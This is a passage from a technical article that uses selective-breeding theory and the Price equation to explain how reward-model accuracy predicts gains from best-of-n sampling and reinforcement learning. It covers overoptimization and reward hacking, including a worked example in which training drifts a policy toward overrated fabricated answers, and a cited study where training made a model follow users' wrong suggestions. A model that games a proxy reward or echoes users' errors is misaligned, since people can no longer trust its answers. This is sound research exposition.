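1.03 × 0.48 × 0.80 × (−0.36) × 0.33 = −0.047 percentage points

A herd that averaged 8,000 kg of milk at 4% fat would have daughters averaging about 8,195 kg at 3.95%. Total fat would still rise from 320 to 324 kg per cow, because the extra milk more than offsets the lower fat percentage. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the dairy pays for. To improve several traits at once, breeders can select on a weighted sum of them, called a selection index. *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943) lists the genetic correlation between each pair of traits among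 the quantities needed to calculate the weights.

### When the selected parents mislead

The correlation that a breeder sees directly, between the measured values of two traits, is the phenotypic correlation. It combines the genetic correlation with an environmental one, which arises when feed, weather or illness affects both traits in the same animal:

r_P = h_X · h_Y · r_G + √(1 − h_X²) · √(1 − h_Y²) · r_E

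Here r_P is the phenotypic correlation and r_E is the environmental correlation, which also includes the genetic effects that don't count towards breeding value. The genetic term dominates when both heritabilities are high, and the environmental term dominates when either is low. In the milk data, r_P is −0.20, and the genetic term contributes about −0.14 of that.

Walsh notes that genetic and phenotypic correlations often have the same sign and a similar size, but can have opposite signs. In a hypothetical herd, the genes that raise milk yield tend to lower fertility, with a genetic correlation of −0.5. Some cows graze on better pasture, which improves both traits, so the environmental correlation is +0.3. If heritability is 0.25 for yield and 0.04 for fertility, the phenotypic correlation is about +0.2.

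If a farmer selects cows one standard deviation above average for yield, those cows might also be 0.2 standard deviations more fertile than average because they grazed better pasture. Their daughters inherit only the breeding values, which for fertility are 0.05 standard deviations below average. Fertility would therefore decline a little with each generation, although anyone who judged the scheme by the selected cows' own fertility would expect it to improve.

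*Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh, 2023) explains that a trait can change among the selected parents without changing in their offspring. This happens when the trait has a phenotypic correlation with the trait that breeders selected, but no genetic correlation. There may be a parallel with language models, since best-of-n sampling gives users the selected responses themselves, whereas reinforcement learning gives them new responses from a changed policy. This parallel is an inference from breeding, and breeding experiments cannot establish it.

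### Measuring the genetic correlation

Researchers cannot observe breeding values directly, so they have to infer the genetic correlation from relatives or from the results of selection. Walsh warns that these estimates have very large sampling errors and usually require extremely large experiments to be precise.

The second method estimates the genetic correlation from two sets of selected lines from the same population. In a fruit fly experiment that Walsh describes, researchers selected some lines for more or fewer bristles on the abdomen and others for more or fewer on the side of the thorax. After 25 generations, the high and low lines differed by 31.0 abdominal bristles under direct selection and by 11.1 under selection on thorax bristles. For thorax bristles, the difference was 35.5 under direct selection and 13.6 under selection on abdominal bristles. Selection on the other trait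 therefore produced 36% and 38% of the difference that direct selection did. The genetic correlation is the square root of the product of those two ratios, or 0.37. This estimate summarizes 25 generations, during which the correlation itself may have changed.

The two methods sometimes agree well. Bohren and colleagues cite a 1953 experiment in which Reeve and Robertson selected fruit flies for wing length in some lines and thorax length in others. The genetic correlation calculated from the responses to selection was close to the estimate from the unselected population.

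### Where the correlation comes from

One source of genetic correlation is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects more than one trait. An allele that makes a cow put more energy into milk may leave less for reproduction, so selecting for it to raise yield can also lower fertility.

The genetic correlation between two traits depends on the balance of effects across genes. Some genes may raise both traits, while others raise one and lower the other. Walsh points out that if these effects cancel, the correlation can be zero even when every gene involved affects both traits. A correlation of zero therefore doesn't show that two traits have separate genetic causes.

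The other source is linkage disequilibrium, in which alleles of different genes occur together more or less often than they would by chance. If a breed of large black cattle is crossed with a breed of small white ones, larger animals will tend to be darker for the first few mixed generations, even if separate genes control size and colour. This happens because the alleles for large size and black coats came from the same breed.

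This kind of correlation fades because reproduction reshuffles the alleles. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, it combines pieces of the chromosomes it received from its two parents. With random mating and no new selection, the association between genes on different chromosomes halves every generation, so about 3% of it remains after five. Genes close together on a chromosome separate less often. If two genes separate in 1% of eggs or sperm, about 60% of their association remains after 50 generations.

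Selection or inbreeding can slow the loss of associations or create new ones. But *Genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection, linkage and inbreeding* models two traits that work best in combination and finds that selection alone can maintain only a small correlation between them. This result applies to a randomly mating population without pleiotropy or linkage (genes near each other). Pleiotropy is therefore the more dependable source of correlation, although continued selection can change that correlation too.

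Breeders cannot tell from a single estimate of r_G how much of it comes from each source. Two herds could have the same genetic correlation today and the same expected correlated response in the next generation, yet the correlation might disappear within a few generations in one herd and last in the other.

### Selecting on an easier trait

Breeders often select on one trait to change another, which they call indirect selection. Sometimes they have no choice. Some measurements of meat quality, for example, require killing the animal. In other cases they could measure the desired trait but would get better results by selecting on a substitute.

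Let Y be the desired trait and X the substitute. Direct selection changes Y by i_Y × h_Y × σ_AY, and indirect selection changes it by i_X × h_X × r_G × σ_AY. Indirect selection is better when

i_X · h_X · r_G > i_Y · h_Y

The substitute therefore needs a high genetic correlation with the desired trait, and either a higher heritability or a higher selection intensity. Walsh gives the example of pine seedlings whose growth rate has a heritability of 0.2 in the field and 0.5 in a greenhouse, where conditions vary less. The breeder wants trees that grow fast in the field. If growth in the two places has a genetic correlation of 0.8, selecting in the greenhouse improves field growth 1.26 times as much as selecting in the field. If the correlation is 0.5, it improves field growth only 0.79 times as much. The two methods give the same improvement at a correlation of 0.63.

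That comparison assumes equal selection intensity, but greenhouse trials may also be cheaper, so the breeder could test more seedlings and select more strictly. Suppose the breeder needs 100 parents and can test 1,000 seedlings in the field or 10,000 in the greenhouse. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises the selection intensity from 1.75 to 2.67. Greenhouse selection then gives about 1.2 times the response of field selection, even with a genetic correlation of only 0.5.

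Falconer, writing in *The American Naturalist* about selection in different environments, thought the correlated response from indirect selection would seldom exceed the response from direct selection. He thought only a large expected rise in heritability could justify selecting animals in an environment other than the one they would live in.

### Many traits at once

With more than two traits, breeders use a matrix form of the equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

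change = Gβ

The selection gradient, β, is a vector that lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait with the others held fixed. The matrix G has the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits elsewhere. For two traits, the change in the first is G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂, where the second term is the correlated response. Lande and Stevan Arnold showed in 1983 how to estimate β by regressing individuals' reproductive success on all their traits together. Under suitable conditions, β points in the direction that raises average fitness fastest, but the population usually moves in a different direction because of G. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, notes that certain optimization algorithms that sample from a bell-shaped distribution update its mean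 in the same way, with the covariance of the samples in place of G.

Applying the one-trait equation to each trait separately can give very wrong answers. In an example from Walsh's 2023 lectures, the selected plants average 10 units less oil, 10 more protein and 100 more yield than the whole crop. The one-trait equation predicts that protein will rise by 2.7 units in the next generation, but the matrix equation predicts 12.3. The selection gradient for protein is negative, so selection acted directly against protein. The selected plants had more protein only because protein is correlated with the other traits.

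### One generation at a time

All these equations use statistics from the population before selection. Walsh writes that, strictly speaking, the breeder's equation is "true for one generation only", because selection changes allele frequencies and therefore the heritability. The genetic correlation changes for the same reason. In practice, the predictions usually remain good for several generations, especially when many genes each have a small effect, since no single allele then changes much in frequency. Over a longer period, the original genetic variances have almost no predictive value.

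Even a one-generation forecast can fail if the environment changes after the breeder measures the population, or if natural selection is acting on a trait that nobody recorded. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* adds that the equation assumes no recent selection, because some effects of earlier selection fade on their own and shift the mean.

In the dairy example, the farmer could multiply the results by ten to forecast ten generations of selection only if the heritabilities, the standard deviations and the genetic correlation stayed the same throughout. The forecast would then be a gain of 1,950 kg of milk and a loss of 0.47 percentage points of fat. To predict the second generation properly, the farmer would have to measure these values again in the first generation of daughters.

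## Why accuracy predicts the gain from one round of selection

Best-of-n sampling resembles one generation of selective breeding. The policy's responses are the population, the proxy reward is the trait the breeder can measure, and the gold reward is the trait the breeder wants. Best-of-n is simpler than breeding in one respect, because the user receives the selected response itself and nothing has to be inherited. The breeders' general equation, in which the gain from selection equals selection intensity × selection accuracy × genetic standard deviation, therefore applies here too, with the standard deviation of the gold reward in place of the genetic one. The equation is exact only for bell-shaped distributions, and the rewards of real responses may not follow them.

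### The expected gain

Suppose that the proxy and gold rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt are jointly normal. Each reward then has a bell-shaped distribution, and the average gold reward rises in a straight line with the proxy reward. A response one standard deviation above average in proxy reward is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in gold reward, where ρ is the proxy-gold correlation. Let e_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner of best-of-n is on average e_n standard deviations above the mean in proxy reward, so

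expected gain in gold reward = ρ · σ_G · e_n

Here σ_G is the standard deviation of the gold reward over the policy's responses to that prompt. The selection intensity e_n is 1.03 at n = 4, 1.77 at n = 16 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. A breeder who keeps the top quarter of a large herd has an intensity of 1.27. Best-of-4 has a lower intensity because nearly a third of random groups of four contain no response from the policy's top quarter.

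If a policy's summaries average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is 0.6, best-of-16 should raise the average to about 7.1. Sampling 1,000 summaries would raise it to 7.9. With a perfect reward model, 16 samples would be enough to raise it to 7.8.

### From accuracy to correlation

Benchmarks report pairwise accuracy instead of ρ, but under the same assumptions each determines the other. Take two random responses to a prompt. The difference in their proxy rewards and the difference in their gold rewards also have correlation ρ. In standard units, the proxy difference is ρ times the gold difference plus √(1 − ρ²) times an independent error. Plot each pair of responses as a point, with the gold difference on one axis and the error on the other, and the points spread evenly in all directions around the centre. The reward model misranks a pair only if its point falls in one of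 two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ. The share of misranked pairs is therefore arccos(ρ)/π, which gives

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the angle in radians. In the other direction, ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). The table converts some typical accuracies, with gains in gold standard deviations.

| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Gain at n = 4 | Gain at n = 16 | Gain at n = 1,000 | ρ² |
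|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.91 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 2.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 2.62 | 0.65 |

Wen and colleagues derived the same relationship as an integral and solved it numerically, because they considered it too complex to solve analytically. The arcsine formula is its exact solution. They modelled the proxy reward as the gold reward plus independent noise, and measured overoptimization by the rise in gold reward divided by the rise in proxy reward. This ratio equals the variance of the gold reward divided by the variance of the proxy reward, which is ρ². The variance ratio has the same form as heritability, with gold reward in place of breeding value and proxy reward in place of phenotype.

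The formula explains why accuracy should predict best-of-n results so well. When experimenters compare reward models using the same policy, prompts and n, σ_G and e_n stay the same and only ρ differs. Accuracy determines ρ, so the most accurate reward model should give the largest gain. The relationship between accuracy and gain is nearly linear for accuracies between 65% and 80%. The formula also fits the observation by Malik and colleagues that the choice of reward model mattered less for stronger policies, whose responses were mostly correct and so had a small σ_G.

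The ρ in the formula describes the policy's own responses, but benchmark pairs usually come from other models. Razin and colleagues measured how much this can matter by training five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy they planned to improve and pairs from a public dataset of other models' responses. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the public pairs (76.2%) had the lowest on the policy's own (58.7%), and the one with the lowest accuracy on the public pairs (63.0%) had the highest on the policy's own (66.0%). By the formula, best-of-16 should gain about 0.85 standard deviations with the reward model that scored 66.0% and only 0.48 with the one that scored 58.7%, so choosing between them by accuracy on the public pairs would give the smaller gain.

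Wen and colleagues found no such benefit from testing on the policy's own responses, perhaps because randomly reversed training labels lower accuracy on all kinds of responses alike.

### The winner's curse

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest of many scores usually reflects some of both. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate its quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse. At 70% accuracy, ρ² is 0.35, so only about a third of the winner's lead in proxy reward is a real lead in gold reward.

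Hu and Tang (2026) derived the size of this effect for systems that improve themselves by trial and error, in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In their experiments, a language model wrote several new versions of its own instructions, tested each on a small set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang treat a version's measured improvement as its true improvement plus two errors. The first error is common to every version in a round, because all are compared with the same current version on the same questions, and the second is specific to each version.

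Let s² be the variance of the true improvements and e² the variance of the specific errors, and assume that everything is normal. The best of K versions then has an expected measured lead over the round's average of

S = e_K · √(s² + e²)

where e_K is the same expected maximum as before. The expected true lead is S multiplied by s²/(s² + e²). When the shared error is zero, that fraction is the heritability and the result is the breeder's equation, R = h²S. Suppose true improvements have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and specific errors one of 4. The best of four versions will appear to lead the average by 5.2 points, but its true lead will be only 1.9.

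Hu and Tang tested the derivation in nine settings by comparing each winner's lead on the questions used for selection with its lead on separate questions. When they selected on 16 questions, the lead on separate questions was 1% to 51% of the lead on the selection questions. Across test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064. It overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites had extreme effects.

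In loops that ran for several rounds on the same questions, scores from the first round with 16 questions overstated the accepted versions' improvement by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted 9.0, although it missed by several points in individual settings. When a new version replaced one that the loop had already selected, the average overstatement was 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7. The derivation assumes new questions in every round, so it applies properly only to the first.

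These loops can reduce their errors by testing on more questions, but scoring a response again doesn't help in best-of-n sampling, because a reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. Despite the winner's curse, the response with the highest score is still the best choice in the normal model, although its score tends to overstate its quality.

### What holds without the bell curve

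Razin and colleagues prove, without any assumption about distributions, that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. Such a model ranks any set of candidates in the same order as the gold reward does, so it picks the best one available regardless of the gaps between its scores. Those gaps do matter in reinforcement learning, where the same researchers show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly.

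For imperfect reward models, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a more general formula than the one for jointly normal rewards. As before, give each response a position u from 0 to 1 according to its proxy reward, so that the winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at position u. The winner's expected gold reward is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

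If Q rises all the way to the top, a larger n always helps. If Q starts to fall before the top, best-of-n can get worse as n grows, and the n at which this happens depends on how close to the top the fall begins. At n = 64, about half the weight in the integral falls on the top 1% of responses.

When the rewards are jointly normal, a single number, the correlation ρ, describes their relationship across the whole range, so accuracy among ordinary responses also helps predict accuracy among the best ones. This may not hold if the rewards are not jointly normal.

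The normal formula cannot be exact when the gold reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half of a policy's answers are right, σ_G is 0.5, and with ρ = 0.6 and n = 16 the formula predicts that 103% of the selected answers will be right. The formula can still be a reasonable approximation when n is small and the predicted gain is well short of the maximum.

### Errors with heavy tails

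The 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines what happens when large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The essay models the proxy as the true value plus an independent error, and optimization as selecting only cases in which the proxy exceeds a threshold.

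In a normal distribution, values become much rarer with each step away from the mean. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the most likely way to reach a very high total is therefore a moderately high value plus a moderately high error, so stricter selection keeps increasing the true value. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, one enormous error is more likely than a large value and a large error together. As the threshold rises, nearly all the cases that pass it do so because of their errors.

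Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give precise conditions for both outcomes, assuming that value and error are independent.

- **Selection eventually gains nothing** if the error is subexponential and the value has a finite mean and much thinner tails. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when two errors have a very large sum, almost always just one of them is very large. The value's tail must also be thinner than the error's by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the selected cases then returns to the average for the whole population.
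- **Selection gains without limit** if the error's tail is thinner than exponential, as a normal tail is, and the value has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Heavy-tailed rewards are less dangerous for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. That policy makes a few responses with enormous scores slightly more common, and it may be no better than the starting policy. Best-of-n cannot do this, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits the proxy reward at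 small n, but the gain in gold reward can still disappear as n grows.

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 512 and gold rewards that had an upper limit. The gain rose steadily when errors were normal and levelled off when they had exponential tails. When errors followed a Student's t-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails), the gain rose and then fell at all six proxy-gold correlations they tried. A higher correlation moved the peak to a larger n and made the fall smaller, but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the gain was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

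### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are independent of quality, selecting on the proxy never does worse on average than choosing at random. If errors depend on quality, selection can be harmful even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Correct answers have scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model gives a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one 67% of the time. But above a score of 4, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by 17 to 1, so best-of-n with a very large n will nearly always return a wrong answer.

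Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive this result in general. They describe best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones, in which a wide enough spread of scores can outweigh a lower mean. Gui and colleagues reproduced the effect with normally distributed errors that were largest for poor responses. In the worst case, best-of-n did worse than random choice. In one case where best-of-n failed, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

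Reward models plausibly make larger errors on some kinds of response than on others, a pattern that no single accuracy figure can show. For example, a fluent but wrong proof may be harder to score than a correct one.

### How real reward models behave

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. The result for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors but don't prove them. Thin-tailed errors that were independent of quality could not have caused the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related.

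Work by Aouad and colleagues indirectly supports the normal model. They prove that if gold rewards are independent and normal, no policy with a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can gain more than σ_G·√(2K). Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect reward model would achieve 1.77. The amount of training data sets a second limit, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A curve based on the two limits explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments with best-of-n and with a directly reweighted policy. This good fit is to average gains, so the normal model could still fail among the very highest scores.

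Wen and colleagues compared the theoretical curve with their own best-of-n results and found outliers. Reward models with similar accuracy also behaved differently as n increased. The gold reward hardly fell with one gold reward model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Such a fall would be impossible if the proxy and gold rewards were jointly normal with a positive correlation.

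Gui and colleagues ran the broadest check, on 65 combinations of task and reward model, using the public responses that Frick and colleagues collected for PPE. Best-of-n rarely got worse as n grew, and every such failure was in code generation. A statistic calculated from only the highest-scoring responses could predict where limiting n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. Accuracy therefore helped predict even failures that occur among the highest-scoring responses, although these data had only 32 responses per prompt and cannot show what happens at a much larger n.

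In a separate test, Gui and colleagues had four reward models select from up to 256 answers per mathematics problem. They found no clear decline in the share of correct selections as n grew when the models saw both the question and the answer. When one model saw only the answer, the share peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. This decline almost disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual format, so missing information alone does not explain it.

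### Regressional and extremal effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two ways in which selection on a proxy can disappoint. Regressional effects, such as the winner's curse, occur with any imperfect measure because selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. Extremal effects occur because the relationship between proxy and goal differs at extreme scores from the one observed at ordinary scores. The observed relationship may have been too simple a summary, or different causes may operate at the extremes. The paper's other two categories cover interventions that break the causal link between proxy and goal, and people or systems that exploit the measure for their own ends.

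Heavy-tailed independent errors are a regressional effect, even though they can eliminate the whole gain. The normal formula accounts for ordinary regressional effects through ρ, so accuracy still predicts the gain when they are present. Extremal effects are a bigger problem for prediction, because a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses may not indicate its accuracy on the responses that selection favours.

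In best-of-n sampling, a developer can look for extremal effects in advance. Every candidate comes from the unchanged policy, so the developer can draw a large sample, check the quality of the highest-scoring responses and choose n accordingly. Learning about the top 0.1% of responses takes a sample of many thousands.

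## Why the same number says less about repeated updates

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses with every update, so its total gain is the sum of many small gains. Each gain depends on how proxy and gold reward vary together among the policy's current responses, but a benchmark measures that relationship only once.

The argument rests on the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection.

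### What one update does to gold reward

An update turns an old policy into a new one. For each response, w is the new probability divided by the old one. A response that goes from 2% to 3% has a w of 1.5. The average of w over the old policy's responses is 1, because the new probabilities sum to 1.

The new policy's mean gold reward is the average of w × gold over the old policy's responses. Subtracting the old mean gives

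change in mean gold reward = E[w · gold] − E[w] · E[gold] = Cov(w, gold)

where E is an average over the old policy's responses and Cov is the covariance over the same responses. Gold reward rises if the update mostly favours better-than-average responses, and falls if it mostly favours worse ones.

The full Price equation has a second term for changes in the individuals themselves, such as when offspring differ from their parents. That term is zero here, because the same response has the same gold reward whichever policy writes it.

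The equation makes no assumption about the training algorithm or the shape of the distributions. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls it simply a notational description of change. It covers best-of-n sampling, where w is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and includes the breeder's equation as a special case. But nobody can calculate w without the new policy, so by itself the equation explains a change only after it has happened.

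### Small steps

A forecast needs a rule for w. The simplest rule multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × proxy), where η is a small step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. After any number of these steps, the policy matches the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty of some strength.

For a small step, exp(η × proxy) is close to 1 + η × proxy. After rescaling, w is close to 1 + η × (proxy − mean proxy). Putting this into the Price equation gives

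change in mean gold reward ≈ η · Cov(proxy, gold) = η · ρ · σ_R · σ_G

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, and ρ and σ_G have the same meaning as in the best-of-n formula. The same step raises the mean proxy reward by about η·σ_R². Each point of proxy reward therefore brings ρσ_G/σ_R points of gold reward, which is the slope of the best straight line for predicting gold from proxy.

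All of these quantities describe the current policy. Pairwise accuracy is informative about ρ, but not about the two standard deviations.

### Adding up the steps

Over a whole run, the gain in gold reward is approximately

η · (Cov₀ + Cov₁ + Cov₂ + …)

where each term is the covariance between proxy and gold reward under the policy at that step. Proxy reward keeps rising as long as the responses differ in proxy reward. Gold reward rises only while the covariance is positive. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same covariance identity to derive the condition for overoptimization: the proxy improves while the true value stalls or falls.

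A test on the starting policy's responses gives information about the first term in this sum, but a benchmark built from other models' responses may not give even that.

The first term would be enough if the covariance never changed, which is the case when proxy and gold reward are jointly normal. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(t × proxy), where t is the sum of all the step sizes, moves its centre but leaves the variances and covariance as they were. The mean gold reward rises by t·ρ·σ_R·σ_G, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is t²σ_R²/2. Eliminating t gives

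gain in gold reward = ρ · σ_G · √(2 · KL)

With ρ = 0.6 and σ_G = 1, the gain is 2.7 at 10 nats and 5.4 at 40 nats, and it never stops growing. The earlier upper limit for normal rewards is this formula without ρ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that a similar limit holds for any reward whose tails under the starting policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

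In the normal model, the gains from training and from best-of-n are both proportional to ρ. Accuracy would therefore rank reward models equally well for both uses, and gold reward would never decline under a reward model with positive ρ. If gold reward does decline, either the rewards were not jointly normal, training produced new kinds of response, or the variation among responses changed in a way that this reweighting would not cause. Mroueh considers a proxy that increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from its starting point. The upper limit on the gold gain is then reduced by a term proportional to a KL divergence, so the limit can rise and then fall.

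### How the covariance begins to change

Reweighting by exp(t × proxy) changes the mean of any fixed quantity at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the proxy. Applying this rule to each part of E[proxy × gold] − E[proxy] × E[gold] gives the rate at which the covariance itself changes:

E[(proxy − mean proxy)² · (gold − mean gold)]

Statisticians call this a third joint cumulant. It is zero for jointly normal rewards. If responses with unusually high or low proxy rewards tend to be worse than average, it is negative and the covariance shrinks as training proceeds. The third cumulant changes too, at a rate that depends on a fourth, and so on. Two reward models can start with the same accuracy and the same ρ but differ in all these higher cumulants.

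### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a policy gives three types of answer to a prompt. Type A is vague, type B is good, and type C is an impressive fabrication that a reward model overrates.

| Type | Starting share | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The proxy-gold correlation is about 0.83, and the reward model correctly ranks 96% of pairs in which one answer is truly better. The policy's mean gold reward starts at 0.38.

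Two other reward models both rank C last. One gives C a proxy reward of −1, which makes it perfectly accurate. It disagrees with the model above only on pairs with exactly one C, which are about 2% of random pairs. The other gives A and B the same proxy reward, so its accuracy is 52% if a tie counts as half right.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Limit of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
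| Ranks C first | 96% | 0.79 | 0.70 | −1 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ranks C last, A and B level | 52% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ranking the three reward models by accuracy gives the right order for best-of-4 sampling. But in the limit of training, the one with 96% accuracy gives a worse result than both others, including one that is barely better than guessing.

The damage comes from the strength of selection, which repetition increases quickly. Suppose a developer uses the first reward model for best-of-4 sampling, trains the policy to reproduce the winners exactly, and then repeats the process with the new policy. Two rounds are equivalent to best-of-16, because the best of four winners is the best of 16 original answers. Mean gold reward after each of the first five rounds is 0.79, 0.70, 0.05, −0.85 and −1.00. The fifth round is equivalent to best-of-1,024, although no round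 compares more than four answers.

The next table follows the small-step rule with the same reward model and shows how the covariance changes along the way.

| Total step size t | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean gold reward | Cov(proxy, gold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 15% | 72% | 14% | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 5% | 63% | 32% | 0.30 | −0.41 |
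| 5 | 0.2% | 21% | 79% | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The reward model stays fixed throughout. At first, most of the variation is between A and B, which it ranks correctly, but once A is rare, most of the variation is between B and C, which it ranks in the wrong order. Gold reward peaks at about 0.61, near t = 1.5, when the covariance reaches zero.

The developer could not have predicted the fall in covariance from the third cumulant at the start. It is slightly positive (0.011), so the covariance rises very slightly before it begins to fall.

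The correlation in this example also depends heavily on the population. If the three types were equally common, the same rewards would have a correlation of −0.5. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a stated base policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward is lower than under that base policy. The reward model that ranks C first is a proxy by this definition, and optimizing it far enough is reward hacking.

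### What a large starting sample could reveal

In principle, the starting distribution is enough to forecast the whole table. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at the ideal end point of training with penalty β, the gain in any reward equals the covariance, over the starting policy's responses, between that reward and the weight exp(proxy/β) divided by its average. This is the Price equation with the whole training run treated as a single update.

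They estimated this quantity from samples for a summarization task and a safety task, and mostly needed fewer than a thousand responses per prompt. The estimates converged more slowly when the penalty was small, because a few high-scoring responses then have most of the weight. They were estimating the gain in the reward that training would optimize. Estimating the gold gain the same way would also require the costly gold reward of each sampled response.

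In the three-type example, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no C. A developer with such a sample would forecast a mean gold reward of about 0.99 at t = 5, but the true value is −0.58. A typical accuracy test has the same weakness because it gives rare types little weight.

### Testing the Price equation on language models

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for language models and tests it in reinforcement learning. In the paper, a trait is any measurable property of a prompt and response, and it hitchhikes if training changes its average level even though the reward does not explicitly target it. Gold reward can hitchhike in this way when training acts on a proxy, although the paper does not study learned reward models.

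Their first test used a simple policy that stored a separate number for each of 16 actions on 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. Each action also had or lacked a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates with GRPO, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced the curves exactly, as it must when every probability is known. With at least 64 sampled actions per update, the estimate of the total change was off by at most 0.0052.

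The second test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each training prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and also trained a version with no suggestions. After 100 updates, they measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it.

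Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, barely changed in how often they followed wrong ones. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information. The final Price estimates, averaged over three runs, differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion.

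For the third test, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 of its internal features, patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from the model. Before training, five of the features correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively and five had almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature values.

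Across 20 updates and three runs, the estimated and measured changes in the ten correlated features had an average correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features with a positive starting correlation generally rose and those with a negative one generally fell, but they mostly stopped moving within three to five updates. The share of correct answers during training kept rising well after that, from 16% to 63% over the run. The starting correlation therefore predicted the direction of change but not its size or how long it lasted, much as the path argument would suggest for gold reward.

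When the researchers trained all the layers, the same text could produce different feature values after an update, so the second term of the Price equation was no longer zero. For the features with a positive starting correlation, the average size of this term was 55% of the average observed change. In all three runs, one feature fell over the first three updates even though the model increasingly favoured texts in which that feature had been strong. This complication affects internal features but not gold reward, which depends only on the prompt and response.

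Each estimate used the updated policy to calculate w, so the close fit does not mean that the Price equation can forecast training. Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting and note that a forecast would need further assumptions about how the policy and its traits evolve.
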